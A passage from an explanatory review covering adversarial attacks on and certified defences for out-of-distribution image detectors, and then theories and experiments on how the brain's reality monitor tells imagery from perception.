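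In a further experiment, the researchers replaced $f$ with an ordinarily trained network, and the AUROC with both groups attacked fell to 2.9%. When they instead kept the robust $f$ and trained the discriminator in the ordinary way, it was 51.1%, so most of the resistance came from the features. The discriminator receives only the output of $f$. If a tiny change to the pixels gives a digit the features of a cat, no rule that uses those features alone can tell the two apart. But the robust features are learned too, so resistance depends heavily on how the network learns them.

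### Scoring noisy copies

Retraining a network takes a lot of computation, and is sometimes impossible for someone who only has the finished model. Stoica and colleagues instead add a step to an existing detector. Their method, ROSS, makes 25 copies of an input, adds different random noise to each, and rates every copy with an existing score such as softmax confidence or fDBD. The graphics processor handles the copies in parallel, so the time per image rose only from 9.6 to 11.4 milliseconds.

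ROSS computes two numbers from the 25 scores. The first is their median, $S_{\text{med}}$. Random noise may disturb the alignment of pixel changes on which an adversarial perturbation depends. The second is the median distance of the scores from $S_{\text{med}}$, written $\sigma_{\text{med}}$, which measures how unstable the score is near the input. Stoica and colleagues expect familiar images to have steadier scores than outliers, so they reward stability:

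$$S_{\text{ROSS}}=\min(S_{95},S_{\text{med}})+\max(0,\,S_{\text{med}}-S_{95})\Big(1+\frac{\lambda}{\sigma_{\text{med}}}\Big)$$

The cut-off $S_{95}$ is the value that 95% of familiar images exceed, and λ is 0.05. Suppose $S_{95}$ is 0.80 and two images both have a median score of 0.90. If the first has an instability of 0.01, its bonus factor is 6 and its final score is 0.80 + 0.10 × 6 = 1.40. If the second has an instability of 0.10, its bonus factor is 1.5 and its final score is 0.95. An image with a median of 0.60, which is below the cut-off, keeps that score however stable it is. The cut-off is there because some outliers get steady but low scores. Dividing the median by the instability gave an average AUROC of 39% on CIFAR-10, worse than guessing.

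At 8/255, the best variant for CIFAR-10, which uses fDBD, had an AUROC of about 59% whether the attack raised the scores of outliers or lowered those of familiar images, compared with about 87% without an attack. The better variants for CIFAR-100 reached about 44%. These are large improvements on the undefended detectors, but 59% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing, and 44% is below it. It is more unusual for a detector to perform similarly against both attacks. PRO, a 2025 method that perturbs each input to lower its score before the outlier test, had an AUROC of 54% on CIFAR-10 when the attack lowered the scores of familiar images and 20% when it raised those of outliers.

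The amount of noise controls a trade-off between detection performance on attacked images and on ordinary ones. The next table shows the AUROC on CIFAR-10 for a variant based on GEN, a score computed from how evenly the classifier spreads its probabilities.

| Noise (standard deviation) | No attack | Familiar images attacked at 8/255 | Outliers attacked at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 91.2% | 44.8% | 18.9% |
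| 0.05 | 89.6% | 54.9% | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 84.7% | 56.9% | 54.3% |
| 0.25 | 58.8% | 55.8% | 50.5% |

At the highest noise level, the attack makes little difference, but only because the detector already performs poorly without it. Stoica and colleagues chose a noise level of 0.1 and describe the loss on ordinary images as minimal, but the FPR95 was 46%, up from 32% at the lowest noise level.

The stability bonus may also matter less than the median. On CIFAR-100, with GEN as the base score, instability alone had an average AUROC of 34%, so familiar images tended to have less stable scores than outliers. The median alone did as well as the full method. The pattern was similar on ImageNet.

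In their main tests, Stoica and colleagues computed the attack's gradient from the base score, not from ROSS's final score. An attacker who knows the defence could target the median directly, or make an outlier's scores steadier so that it receives the bonus. In an appendix, they report an adaptive attack that averages gradients over random noise. It did less damage than the standard attack, leaving the AUROC about 3 percentage points higher. They argue that gradients of the base score are more precise because averages over noise vary a lot.

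They report this check only for CIFAR-10, with five noisy copies and an ε of 4/255. The result is also questionable because an attacker who knows the defence can always use the standard attack. If the adaptive attack does worse, its search was probably poor. The 59% is therefore best read as an upper estimate of how well ROSS would hold up.

### What a guarantee covers

All the scores under attack so far depend on which attacks someone has tried. In *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) retested two published defences, ATOM and ACET, and found both much less robust than the paper that introduced ATOM had claimed. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar images and house numbers as the outliers, better attacks reduced the AUROC from above 94% on unperturbed images to 24% for ATOM and 5% for ACET.

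A certified defence avoids this problem by proving that no perturbation up to ε can raise an outlier's score above a certain value. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) does this with interval bound propagation, which treats each pixel as a range of possible values and calculates the resulting range of every later quantity in the network. Suppose a unit computes $2a - 3b$, with $a$ between 0.49 and 0.51 and $b$ between 0.19 and 0.21. Its largest possible value is $2(0.51) - 3(0.19) = 0.45$, and its smallest is $2(0.49) - 3(0.21) = 0.35$. Repeating this through all the layers gives an upper limit on the classifier's confidence.

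The method ignores the connections between quantities. If two units both equal $a$, their difference is always zero, but the interval calculation allows anything from −0.02 to 0.02. Such errors build up from layer to layer, so the limits become useless in deep networks unless training keeps them tight. Bitterwolf and colleagues' training method, GOOD, minimises the upper limit on confidence for a large collection of outliers. In one example, it guarantees that a CIFAR-10 classifier's confidence about a photograph of a chimpanzee stays below 22.7% for every perturbation up to 0.01. A classifier that was completely uncertain among the ten classes would have a confidence of 10%.

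The guaranteed AUROC compares the scores of unperturbed familiar images with the upper limits on outliers' scores. When house numbers were the familiar images, it was at least 97.3% against all four collections of outliers in the main test, at an ε of 0.03, or almost 8/255. The classifier was still 96.3% accurate. This is strong evidence that learned features can support a resistant detector.

CIFAR-10 is harder because the training outliers came from a large web collection that still contained pictures of CIFAR-10's ten classes, even after Bitterwolf and colleagues had removed the CIFAR images. Forcing low confidence around an outlier picture of a cat also lowers the confidence on cats in the dataset, so the researchers applied the limit only to the easiest part of each training batch. The table gives the AUROC with CIFAR-100 as the outliers and ε = 0.01.

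| Share of training outliers with a limit | No attack | Strongest attack tried | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.9% | 22.5% | 0.0% |
| 40% | 89.6% | 38.2% | 24.8% |
| 80% | 85.6% | 48.2% | 42.3% |
| 100% | 70.0% | 54.7% | 54.2% |

Meinke and colleagues reduced this cost by splitting the work between two networks. One is an ordinary classifier trained with outlier exposure. The other is a small discriminator that estimates the probability $p(i\mid x)$ that an image is familiar, and interval bounds apply only to this second network. The combined system, ProoD, gives each class the probability

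$$p(y\mid x)=p(y\mid x,i)\,p(i\mid x)+\frac{1}{K}\big(1-p(i\mid x)\big)$$

If the discriminator's output for an outlier can't exceed 0.2 under any allowed perturbation, then with ten classes the confidence can't exceed 1 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.28, even if the attacker makes the classifier completely certain. The classifier handles ordinary outliers, and the discriminator limits how much confidence perturbed ones can receive.

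With CIFAR-10 as the familiar images, ProoD was 95% accurate, about the same as an undefended classifier. Against house numbers, its AUROC was 98.3% without an attack and 54.1% under the strongest attack tried at ε = 0.01. The guaranteed minimum was 53.3%, so a better attack could lower the AUROC by at most 0.8 points, but the true worst case is close to chance. The discriminator alone had a higher guarantee, 65.6%, but its AUROC without an attack was only 72.6%, so there is still a trade-off between guaranteed detection and detection without an attack.

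Each guarantee applies to a particular outlier and its perturbed versions. It doesn't ensure that a new kind of outlier will have a low score to begin with, and it doesn't cover rotations or colour shifts that change pixels by more than ε. GOOD and ProoD also don't protect familiar images from rejection. Meinke and colleagues chose not to protect them, partly because doing so would reduce accuracy and partly because a perturbed familiar image may be so atypical that a detector ought to reject it. They also report that no method at the time, including theirs, could give a useful guarantee for FPR95, which is closer to what someone running a detector needs to know.

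### Is detection any easier than classification?

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that if a detector of adversarial examples withstands perturbations up to ε, it can be used to build a classifier that withstands perturbations up to ε/2. This limits how much easier it can be to notice that someone has tampered with an image than to classify it correctly anyway.

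Such a construction starts with a detector that accepts clean images, which the classifier labels correctly. For any perturbed version within ε of a clean image, either the detector rejects it or the classifier still labels it correctly. Suppose someone receives an image that an attacker has moved by at most ε/2. They search all the images within ε/2 of it until they find one that the detector accepts. The search must succeed, because the clean original is among them. Any accepted image they find is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, so the classifier labels it correctly.

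Such a search would take far too long in practice, and Tramèr uses the result mainly to check published claims. For 12 of 14 detectors, the reported performance implied an inefficient classifier far more robust than any researchers had built. More likely, the tests had overstated how well the detectors worked.

The argument does not apply directly to outliers. It requires a clean original that the detector accepts and a correct label for the search to recover, but a handwritten digit has no correct label among animals and vehicles. A good detector would reject the digit and everything close to it, so the search would find nothing. An out-of-distribution detector may also accept a perturbed cat that the classifier labels a frog, and by the standard of Chen and colleagues it should. The search could then return the wrong label.

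With the 80% setting, GOOD's CIFAR-10 classifier was 90.1% accurate and had guarantees against perturbations of 0.01 around outliers, whereas Bitterwolf and colleagues cite 71.2% accuracy for a classifier certified to keep its labels under perturbations of 2/255. Protecting only the outliers evidently sacrifices less accuracy. The advantage is smaller for a detector that has to withstand attacks on both familiar images and outliers, since telling them apart is itself a two-class classification.

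Tramèr's result applies more directly to the kind of monitor that Butlin and colleagues sketched, which ought to reject a cat that the first-order network represents as a frog. If the monitor reliably caught such errors for every perturbation up to size ε, it could in principle be used to correct the first-order network's mistakes for perturbations up to ε/2, although this might take an impractical amount of computing.

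## Why does the theory expect reality monitors to err?

A reality monitor can err without an attacker, because the brain's own signals can resemble signals from the world. PRM doesn't specify exactly how the monitor tells them apart, so predicting its errors requires a more specific model. In one model, the monitor compares the signal's strength with a threshold. In Gershman's model, it is a discriminator, and in a third, it estimates the signal's precision. All three imply that even a healthy brain will make mistakes.

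### Why imagined and real signals resemble each other

*Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?* (Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea, 2026) explains why imagination and perception share machinery, using the example of someone who imagines turning a sofa to work out whether it will fit through a door. The imagined sofa is a useful guide only if it behaves as a real one would, which requires everything the brain has learned about how objects look as they turn. A second perceptual system, used only for imagining, could hold this knowledge without any risk of confusion, but it would be a very inefficient use of neural tissue. Copying only the current image of the sofa would take less tissue, but the copy would be no more useful for working out what happens next than a photograph of a video game. Running the simulation in the perceptual system itself is more efficient, but activity in that system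 then no longer shows by itself whether there is a sofa.

Imagined and real signals still differ on average, which Dijkstra, Kok and Fleming (2022), in *Perceptual reality monitoring*, trace to the route each signal takes. Signals from the eye enter the primary visual cortex through its middle layer and strongly drive the cells there. Imagery starts in higher visual areas and travels back through feedback connections, which mostly adjust existing activity. Cells in the higher areas respond to larger parts of the visual field, so the signal they send back is coarser. Imagery is therefore usually weaker and less detailed than perception, but a vivid image may be as strong as a faint stimulus.

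The monitor's other cues aren't decisive either. Intention is one, but intrusive images arise without it, and attention gives people some voluntary control over what they perceive. Eye movements shift the image of a real object across the retina, but recent findings suggest that the brain also shifts its internally generated representations when the eyes move. Dijkstra and colleagues conclude that no single cue always separates imagery from perception.

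### A threshold on signal strength

Dijkstra and Fleming (2023), in *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*, propose a model in which imagined and external signals add up, and the monitor judges the total to be real if it exceeds a reality threshold. The model uses signal detection theory, which treats a judgement as a comparison between a noisy signal and a cut-off, called the criterion. A simplified version is

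$$s = x + v + n, \qquad \text{“real” if } s > T$$

where $x$ is the contribution of the stimulus, $v$ is that of imagery, $n$ is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and $T$ is the threshold. Suppose a stimulus contributes 2 and imagery contributes 1. The chance of a "real" verdict is the share of a bell curve, centred on the average signal, that lies above the threshold.

| Situation | Average signal | "Real" with T = 1.5 | "Real" with T = 2.5 |
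|---|---|---|---|
| No stimulus, no imagery | 0 | 6.7% | 0.6% |
| No stimulus, imagery | 1 | 30.9% | 6.7% |
| Stimulus, no imagery | 2 | 69.1% | 30.9% |
| Stimulus, imagery | 3 | 93.3% | 69.1% |

With the threshold at 1.5, imagining raises false acceptances from 6.7% to 30.9%, but it also raises correct "real" verdicts from 69.1% to 93.3%. Sensitivity, the distance between the average signals with and without a stimulus in units of the noise, stays at 2. Imagery has moved both averages up by the same amount, so the person is no worse at telling a stimulus from its absence, only readier to call a signal real. (If imagining also added noise of its own, with a standard deviation of 1, sensitivity would fall to about 1.4.)

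Raising the threshold to 2.5 cancels the extra false acceptances, but the monitor then recognises only 30.9% of real stimuli when the person is not imagining anything.

Someone who imagines nothing but lowers their threshold to 0.5 would produce the same figures, saying "real" 30.9% of the time without a stimulus and 93.3% of the time with one. So we can't tell from these rates alone whether imagery strengthened the signal or only made the person more willing to say "real". The two can be easier to distinguish if we know what the person imagined. Dijkstra and Fleming's full model has separate signals for left-tilted and right-tilted stripes, and imagining left-tilted stripes strengthens only the left-tilted signal, whereas a general willingness to say "real" would affect verdicts about both.

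Dijkstra and Fleming compare their model with two rivals. In one, the brain keeps imagery and perception apart, so imagery has no effect on the verdict. In the other, named after a 1910 experiment by Mary Cheves West Perky, the brain attributes a signal that matches the person's imagery to imagination and subtracts it. The simplified example gives the following rates when imagery and stimulus match and the threshold is 1.5:

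| What the monitor judges | "Real" without a stimulus | "Real" with a stimulus |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulus and imagery added | 30.9% | 93.3% |
| Stimulus alone | 6.7% | 69.1% |
| Stimulus minus imagery | 0.6% | 30.9% |

The models' predictions about vividness also differ. If the signals mix, people who judge a matching stimulus to be real should report more vivid imagery than people who judge it to be imagined, because the combined signal determines both the judgment and the vividness rating. If the brain subtracts imagery, people who judge the stimulus to be imagined should report more vivid imagery, since only strong imagery could have cancelled the stimulus. If the brain keeps the two signals separate, the judgment should be unrelated to the vividness of imagery.

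*Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality* derives a prediction about confidence in a similar way. If people know how much their imagery contributes, they should be less confident in "real" verdicts while imagining. If they don't, imagery should make them more confident.

The model predicts the direction of these differences but is much less informative about how often people err. In the published version, a stimulus contributes 1, imagery contributes 2.5 in an average person, and the threshold is also 2.5. Imagery alone would then pass the threshold about half the time, far more often than anyone mistakes a daydream for a real scene.

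Strength is also unlikely to be the only cue. The idea that vivid appearances feel real and faint ones imaginary goes back to David Hume. The review *Imagery* objects that people can vividly imagine impossible things. The review uses "strength" for a combination of vividness, plausibility, fidelity, controllability and anything else that helps tell imagery from reality. This broad definition makes the threshold model more plausible but harder to test, because almost any cue could count as strength.

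A defender of PRM does not have to accept the threshold model. *How does your brain know what's real?*, a conference abstract by Ekhlasi, Olsson and colleagues (2026), associates that model with Fleming's higher-order state space theory, in which vividness is the main cue, whereas PRM posits a dedicated signal for reality. *How brains build higher order representations of uncertainty* (2025) similarly describes the monitor in Fleming's theory as assessing how strong a representation is, and the monitor in PRM as also estimating whether the representation's source is external or internal. Evidence against a pure strength threshold would therefore count against Fleming's theory more directly than against PRM. But PRM's monitor still has to estimate the source from overlapping cues.

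### A generator and a discriminator

Gershman's discriminator tries to tell real pairs of sensory data $x$ and causes $z$ from simulated ones. The discriminator and the generator learn by optimising

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{P(x)\,G(z\mid x)}\big[\log D(x,z)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{P(z)\,G(x\mid z)}\big[\log\big(1-D(x,z)\big)\big]$$

Here $D(x,z)$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a pair is real. The discriminator learns to increase the first term by giving real pairs a high value, and the second by giving simulated pairs a low value. The generator $G$ learns to make both terms smaller.

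To find the best possible discriminator for a given generator, consider one particular pair. Let $r$ be its probability density among real pairs and $g$ its density among simulated ones. The discriminator should choose the $D$ that maximises $r\log D + g\log(1-D)$. Setting the derivative, $r/D - g/(1-D)$, to zero gives

$$D^*(x,z)=\frac{r(x,z)}{r(x,z)+g(x,z)}$$

Gershman puts the generator's distribution in the numerator of this formula, which does not fit his description of $D$ as the probability that a pair is real. The version here follows from the objective.

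If a pair is three times as common among real pairs as among simulated ones, the best output is 0.75. A discriminator that calls every such pair real is wrong about a quarter of them, and no other rule does better with the same information. If the generator is perfect, $r$ equals $g$ for every pair, so the best output is always 0.5 and the discriminator can do no better than chance.

This limit is awkward for a theory of reality monitoring because successful GAN training makes the discriminator useless, but a brain has to keep its monitor working while its model of the world improves. Some difference between simulated and real signals must remain, and the weakness of feedback connections is a plausible candidate. *Beyond the reducing valve* (2026) derives a related prediction by combining a generator and discriminator with a reality threshold. When a computer builds up an artificial image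 step by step, people should accept it as real after fewer steps if a generator that has learned what natural images look like constrains the process.

Monitoring can also fail because one of the two components is damaged. A faulty generator produces data and interpretations that are very improbable in the real world. A healthy discriminator should reject them, so the person has strange experiences but does not believe them. If the discriminator is faulty too, the person may accept the strange content and develop a delusion. Gershman applies this to Capgras delusion, in which someone believes that an impostor has replaced a family member. He cites patients with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex who recognise familiar faces without the usual bodily response but do not develop the delusion, which he explains by proposing that their discriminator still works.

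A faulty discriminator with a healthy generator should at first cause a different problem, in which the person might mistake ordinary imagined content for something they saw. Gershman predicts that the generator would later produce less realistic simulations, because the brain would learn from imagined stimuli as if they were real data. He suggests testing this by studying how people with schizophrenia or prefrontal damage learn statistical patterns.

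### Precision instead of strength

The preprint *Perceptual reality monitoring as higher-order inference on sensory precision* (2025) proposes that the monitor evaluates the precision of a sensory signal. Precision is the inverse of variance, so it is high when a signal varies little. Olawole-Scott and Yon (2023), in *Expectations About Precision Bias Metacognition and Awareness*, note that Bayesian models of the mind already give such estimates of reliability a role in perception. The preprint extends this role to judging what is real, and aims to explain the effects of both expectation and imagery.

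Two series of readings from a sensory signal can have the same average strength but different precision. For example, the series 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.1 and the series 0.5, 1.0, 3.0, 3.5 both average 2, so a threshold on average strength would not distinguish them. Their variances are 0.005 and 1.625, which gives precisions of 200 and about 0.6. A monitor that uses precision would be far more likely to accept the steadier series.

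Strength and precision therefore lead to different predictions in some cases. A monitor of precision could class a faint but sharp and steady stimulus as real even though it falls below a strength threshold. It could also class an intense but unstable image as unreal even though the image passes that threshold. Imagery that added a fixed amount to every reading would strengthen the signal but leave its variance unchanged, so it would not make the signal more precise. A precision account can explain why imagining leads to more "real" verdicts only if imagery makes the signal more consistent or affects the monitor's estimate in some other way.

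Expectation could have such an effect. In the simplest Bayesian model, a sensory signal with a precision of 1 and an expectation with a precision of 3 combine into an estimate with a precision of 4. If the monitor evaluated this estimate rather than the signal, someone who strongly expected a stimulus would overestimate how well they were seeing it. These differences follow from the definition of precision, and a full model could add assumptions that remove some of them. Precision and strength will also often be hard to separate in practice, because imagery tends to be lower in both.

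### Errors from overlap and errors from the boundary

All three models have the same limit. Where internal and external sources can produce the same signal, a monitor that has only the signal must give both the same verdict, and sometimes the verdict will be wrong. If the two sources are equally common, the lowest error rate that any monitor can reach is

$$\frac{1}{2}\int \min\big(p_{\text{ext}}(s),\,p_{\text{int}}(s)\big)\,ds$$

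where $p_{\text{ext}}$ and $p_{\text{int}}$ are the probability densities of the signal $s$ for external and internal sources. At each value of the signal, the best monitor chooses the more likely source, and it errs when the signal came from the other one.

In the threshold example, imagery alone gives an average signal of 1 and a stimulus alone gives 2. The best threshold is halfway between them, at 1.5, where the monitor accepts 30.9% of the images and rejects 30.9% of the stimuli. These are overlap errors, which no threshold can remove. Moving the threshold to 2.5 changes the rates to 6.7% and 69.1%, which raises the average error to 37.9%. The extra 7 percentage points come from the badly placed threshold, and the monitor could avoid them without better information.

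The threshold that minimises errors depends on how common each source is. If imagery alone occurs three times as often as a stimulus, that threshold rises to about 2.6, and the monitor rejects 73% of real stimuli although nothing is wrong with it. Dijkstra and Fleming suggest that context may change people's thresholds in this way. Someone in 1910 had little reason to expect a hidden projector, so a high threshold may have made sense.

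Which errors are unavoidable also depends on the information available to the monitor. If it could detect when the person was imagining, it could use a threshold of 2 during imagery and 1 at other times. The rate of each kind of error would then be 15.9% in both cases, whereas a fixed threshold of 1.5 gives 30.9% false acceptances during imagery. An extra cue such as voluntary control can therefore reduce overlap, but only to the extent that the cue is reliable.

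Boundary errors are likely because the correct boundary depends on how noisy the brain is. Michel argues that the monitor probably can't track the noise in every group of neurons and relies on assumptions instead. Suppose cells become more excitable and the average signal rises by 1 while the threshold stays at 1.5. False acceptances rise from 6.7% to 30.9%, the same increase as with imagery, even though the person is imagining nothing. Michel suggests that a similar mistake may explain why people are overconfident about what they see at the edge of vision, where the monitor may underestimate the noise.

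The opposite mistake may help explain blindsight, in which people with damage to the primary visual cortex respond to things they report not seeing. Suppose the damage halves the signal from a stimulus to 1 and the standard deviation of the noise to 0.5. Sensitivity is still 2, so the brain could still use the signal to guide behaviour. But a monitor that keeps its threshold at 1.5 now accepts only 15.9% of stimuli, down from 69.1%. Halving the threshold to 0.75 would restore the original rates. In real patients the damage may also reduce sensitivity, but the example shows how someone could lose the experience of seeing without losing all the information.

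False rejections can also occur when a real stimulus resembles an internal signal. An image projected from a contact lens moves with the eye, as the shadow of a retinal blood vessel does. Objects in the world generally don't move this way, so PRM predicts that the monitor will discard the image and it will fade from consciousness. Michel says this is what usually happens. Making the image brighter might not prevent the fading if the monitor relies on the image's movement.

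Hallucinations could come from overlap, a badly placed boundary or both. In Dijkstra and Fleming's model, internal activity can become strong enough to pass a normal threshold, or the threshold can be so low that an ordinary mental image passes it. Vivid imagery also makes the boundary harder to place because it increases the overlap. In *Perceptual reality monitoring*, Dijkstra and colleagues mention a proposal that overactive sensory areas may be enough to explain hallucinations in people without a psychiatric disorder, whereas hallucinations in schizophrenia may also involve a faulty monitor. How often someone hallucinates would not be enough to distinguish these causes.

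### Predictions for human errors

The threshold model gives the most definite predictions:

- False acceptances should increase with the strength of imagery. In the worked example, doubling the contribution of imagery from 1 to 2 raises them from 30.9% to 69.1%. People with vivid imagery should make more of these errors unless their thresholds are higher too.
- Errors should depend on whether the content matches. Imagining left-tilted stripes should make people more likely to report real left-tilted stripes, with little or no effect on reports of right-tilted ones.
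- Errors should run in both directions, with people taking strong images for real stimuli and weak stimuli for images. If imagery adds to a matching stimulus, it should reduce false rejections, from 30.9% to 6.7% in the example. If the brain subtracts imagery, they should rise to 69.1%.

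## When do people confuse imagination and reality?

In experiments, some healthy people take a real picture for something they imagined, and others report a stimulus they only imagined. Findings conflict on which error becomes more common when the mental image matches the stimulus. The threshold model predicts that a matching image makes people more likely to call a signal real, and the model named after Perky predicts the opposite.

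### Missing a picture on the wall

Perky asked people to imagine objects at a certain place on a wall and, without telling them, projected pictures of the same objects there. According to Dijkstra and Fleming, none of the participants noticed the pictures, and her report includes the remark "if I hadn't known I was imagining, I would have thought it real". The participants had made false rejections, as the subtraction model predicts.

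People who miss a picture while imagining may see it less well, or may only be less willing to call what they saw real, and a count of misses cannot distinguish the two. Sydney Segal and Fusella later separated these possibilities by showing a stimulus on a random half of the trials and asking participants how certain they were of each answer. In *Imagery*, Adam Reeves reports that sensitivity to the stimulus was 2.74 when participants imagined nothing and 1.70 when they imagined something. Segal and Fusella found no significant change in the criterion, which measures how readily participants answered "yes", but when Reeves recalculated it from their graphs, he found a small shift towards answering "no".

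Adding imagery to the stimulus or subtracting it leaves sensitivity unchanged, so neither explains this result. If noise from imagery caused the whole drop in sensitivity from 2.74 to 1.70, the total noise would have to grow by about 60%.

Reeves argues that an image matching the target strengthens the target's signal, but that any image also adds noise in proportion to that signal. If, for illustration, a matching image multiplies the signal by 1.5 and adds noise with a standard deviation of half the original signal, sensitivity to a faint stimulus rises from 0.5 to about 0.73, while sensitivity to a clear one falls from 3 to about 2.5. This could explain why some experiments find that imagery helps people see and others find that it interferes.

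Reeves cites experiments from his laboratory that count against distraction, a simpler explanation for the interference. The loss of sensitivity lasted four to five seconds after people cleared the image from their minds. It disappeared when they imagined the picture behind the target instead of on top of it, although this should be just as distracting.

He also notes that imagery can interfere with vision even when nobody could mistake the mental image for the target. Some of what researchers call the Perky effect may therefore not involve reality monitoring. Failing to detect a picture is a different mistake from detecting it and attributing it to imagination.

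### Reporting a pattern that is not there

*Mistaking imagination for reality* (Dijkstra, Mazor and colleagues, 2021) reports errors in the other direction. Online participants watched two-second clips of flickering noise and said whether each contained a grating, a pattern of parallel stripes. In the first experiment, a grating gradually appeared on half the trials, at a strength chosen so that each person would be right about 70% of the time. In some blocks of trials, participants also imagined the grating they were looking for.

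The researchers calculated each person's criterion from two rates:

$$c=-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(H)+z(F)\big]$$

$H$ is the share of gratings the person reports, and $F$ is the share of trials without a grating on which they report one anyway. The function $z$ converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A lower $c$ means the person is more willing to report a grating. If imagery adds a fixed amount to every signal, as in the simple threshold model, $c$ falls by that amount.

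Among the 96 people in the first experiment, imagining the grating lowered the criterion from 0.26 to −0.06. These values and the average sensitivities imply that false acceptances rose from about 12% to 23% and correct reports from about 74% to 80%. In the threshold model, the mental image added less than a fifth as much to the signal as the faint grating did.

The researchers had told these participants that 75% of trials would contain a grating, which may have encouraged them to report one. In the second experiment, with 98 people, gratings appeared on either 20% or 80% of trials, and participants knew which rate to expect. They were more willing to report a grating when gratings were common. Imagery shifted the criterion by a similar amount in both cases, so its effect didn't depend on a strong expectation of seeing one.

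A third experiment, with 36 people, tested whether the content of the image matters. In some blocks, participants looked for a grating tilted one way while imagining one tilted the other way. *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality* (2024) later repeated this comparison in two larger groups. The table gives the average criterion in all five experiments.

| Experiment | People | No imagery | Matching imagery | Non-matching imagery |
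|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, first | 96 | 0.26 | −0.06 | not tested |
| 2021, second | 98 | 0.53 | 0.32 | not tested |
| 2021, third | 36 | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.55 |
| 2024, first | 102 | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| 2024, second | 111 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.32 |

Matching imagery lowered the criterion every time, and non-matching imagery never changed it significantly. This supports the prediction that content matters, but the evidence is weaker than it looks in the table, because the difference between matching and non-matching imagery fell just short of statistical significance in the first 2024 experiment.

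The error rates in the third 2021 experiment are also difficult to explain with the threshold model, which predicts little or no increase in false acceptances with non-matching imagery. Non-matching imagery increased them by 5.4 percentage points, about as much as matching imagery did (5.3). The criterion differed between the two conditions only because matching imagery raised correct reports by 6.3 points while non-matching imagery lowered them by 8.6.

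Dijkstra and colleagues suggest that some participants saw the stripes they were imagining and answered "yes" even though those stripes had the wrong tilt. A few participants in the second experiment said they believed stripes of the other tilt sometimes appeared. This explanation would reconcile the results with the threshold model, but a yes-or-no answer doesn't show which stripes the person thought they saw.

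The results on vividness are also mixed. People who rated their imagery as more vivid during practice made more false acceptances in all three experiments. In the first experiment, they did so even in blocks where they were not supposed to imagine anything. Vividness also did not predict how much imagery shifted their criterion in that experiment, and the researchers found a weak relationship between the two only when they pooled all three. Some people may need less evidence before saying that they see something, whether on a screen or in their mind.

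Participants may also have guessed what the researchers expected. After the second experiment, 51 of the 98 said imagining had influenced their answers. Their criterion shifted by 0.29 on average, compared with 0.05 among the 26 who denied any influence. The people most affected may have been the most likely to notice, or those who suspected an effect may have answered to match.

*Imagery adds stimulus-specific sensory evidence to perceptual detection* (Dijkstra, Kok and Fleming, 2022) tested people with gratings of different strengths. People reported seeing weaker gratings when they imagined a matching grating than when they imagined a non-matching one or nothing. Dijkstra and Fleming take this as evidence that imagery adds a similar amount of signal however strong the stimulus is. Attention to a feature such as tilt instead amplifies the incoming signal, which makes people better at detecting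 it.

### One critical trial per person

People who are told to look for gratings know that real ones may appear, but Perky's participants had no such warning. Over repeated trials, people can also work out what a study is about and adjust their answers. Quanta Magazine's *Is it real or imagined* (2023) mentions this problem in discussing why attempts to replicate Perky's findings had mixed results. Dijkstra and Fleming therefore tested each person only once.

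Researchers asked people to imagine a tilted grating in flickering noise ten times and rate its vividness each time from 1 to 5. On the tenth trial, a real grating slowly appeared, with either the same tilt or the perpendicular one. The researchers asked only afterward whether there had been a grating on the screen. People could answer that there had been only noise and that they had imagined any grating they saw.

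Of the 146 people whose imagery matched the grating, 41% said it was real, compared with 25% of the 126 whose imagery did not match. In the matching group, those who judged the grating real rated their imagery on that trial as more vivid than the others did (3.12 compared with 2.16). Both results fit the threshold model and contradict the subtraction model. Even with matching imagery, most people attributed a real grating to their imagination or failed to see it.

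These figures exclude 36 people who reported a grating with the wrong tilt. In the non-matching group, the wrong tilt was the one they had been imagining, so the 25% may leave out some people who mistook what they imagined for a real grating.

In a second experiment, the last trial showed only noise, with no grating. The researchers recruited people until 40 had reported seeing a grating anyway, about 12% of the final sample of 339. Those 40 rated the vividness of their imagery on that trial at 2.80 on average, compared with 2.29 for everyone else. Because no grating was shown, they could not have been rating a real one by mistake.

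People who had rated their imagery as more vivid in the nine earlier trials were more likely to report a grating when there was none. But when there was a matching grating, they were less likely to call it real. Those who attributed it to imagination had given their imagery an average vividness of 2.48 in the earlier trials, compared with 2.11 for those who judged it real.

Dijkstra and Fleming present both findings as evidence that vivid imagery makes reality monitoring harder. That is a reasonable summary of the errors, but a model with one fixed threshold predicts only the first finding, because stronger imagery should help a matching grating pass it. If vivid imagers had higher thresholds, that could explain the second finding but would make the first harder to explain. Extra noise from vivid imagery might explain both. The second finding is only just significant ($p$ = 0.043), so it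 may be due to chance.

The experiment does not explain why Perky's participants behaved so differently. People may have had high thresholds in 1910, or, as Dijkstra and Fleming suggest, her result may have been a false positive from a small sample. Dijkstra and colleagues add that the older studies asked people to concentrate on describing their imagery, whereas studies that ask people to concentrate on the screen usually find the opposite effect. Nobody has yet tested this by varying where people direct their attention within one experiment.

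### Do people notice their own errors?

In both experiments in *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality*, Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming asked people to rate their confidence after every answer. People who know that imagery affects their answers should be less confident in them while imagining.

In the second experiment, people were slightly more confident that a grating was present when they were imagining one, with an average rating of 54 compared with 51 without imagery. They also gave these answers faster. Both differences suggest that imagining a grating made the evidence for one seem stronger. The first experiment showed the same pattern in confidence, but it was not statistically significant.

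Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming also estimated how much evidence people needed before they answered "yes" or "no" with high confidence. If people have no insight, these two cut-offs should move with the criterion and stay equally far from it. If they have full insight, the cut-offs should stay where they are while the criterion moves, which leaves the "yes" cut-off further from it than the "no" cut-off. In the researchers' simulation of full insight, the two distances differed by 0.4, twice the shift in the criterion.

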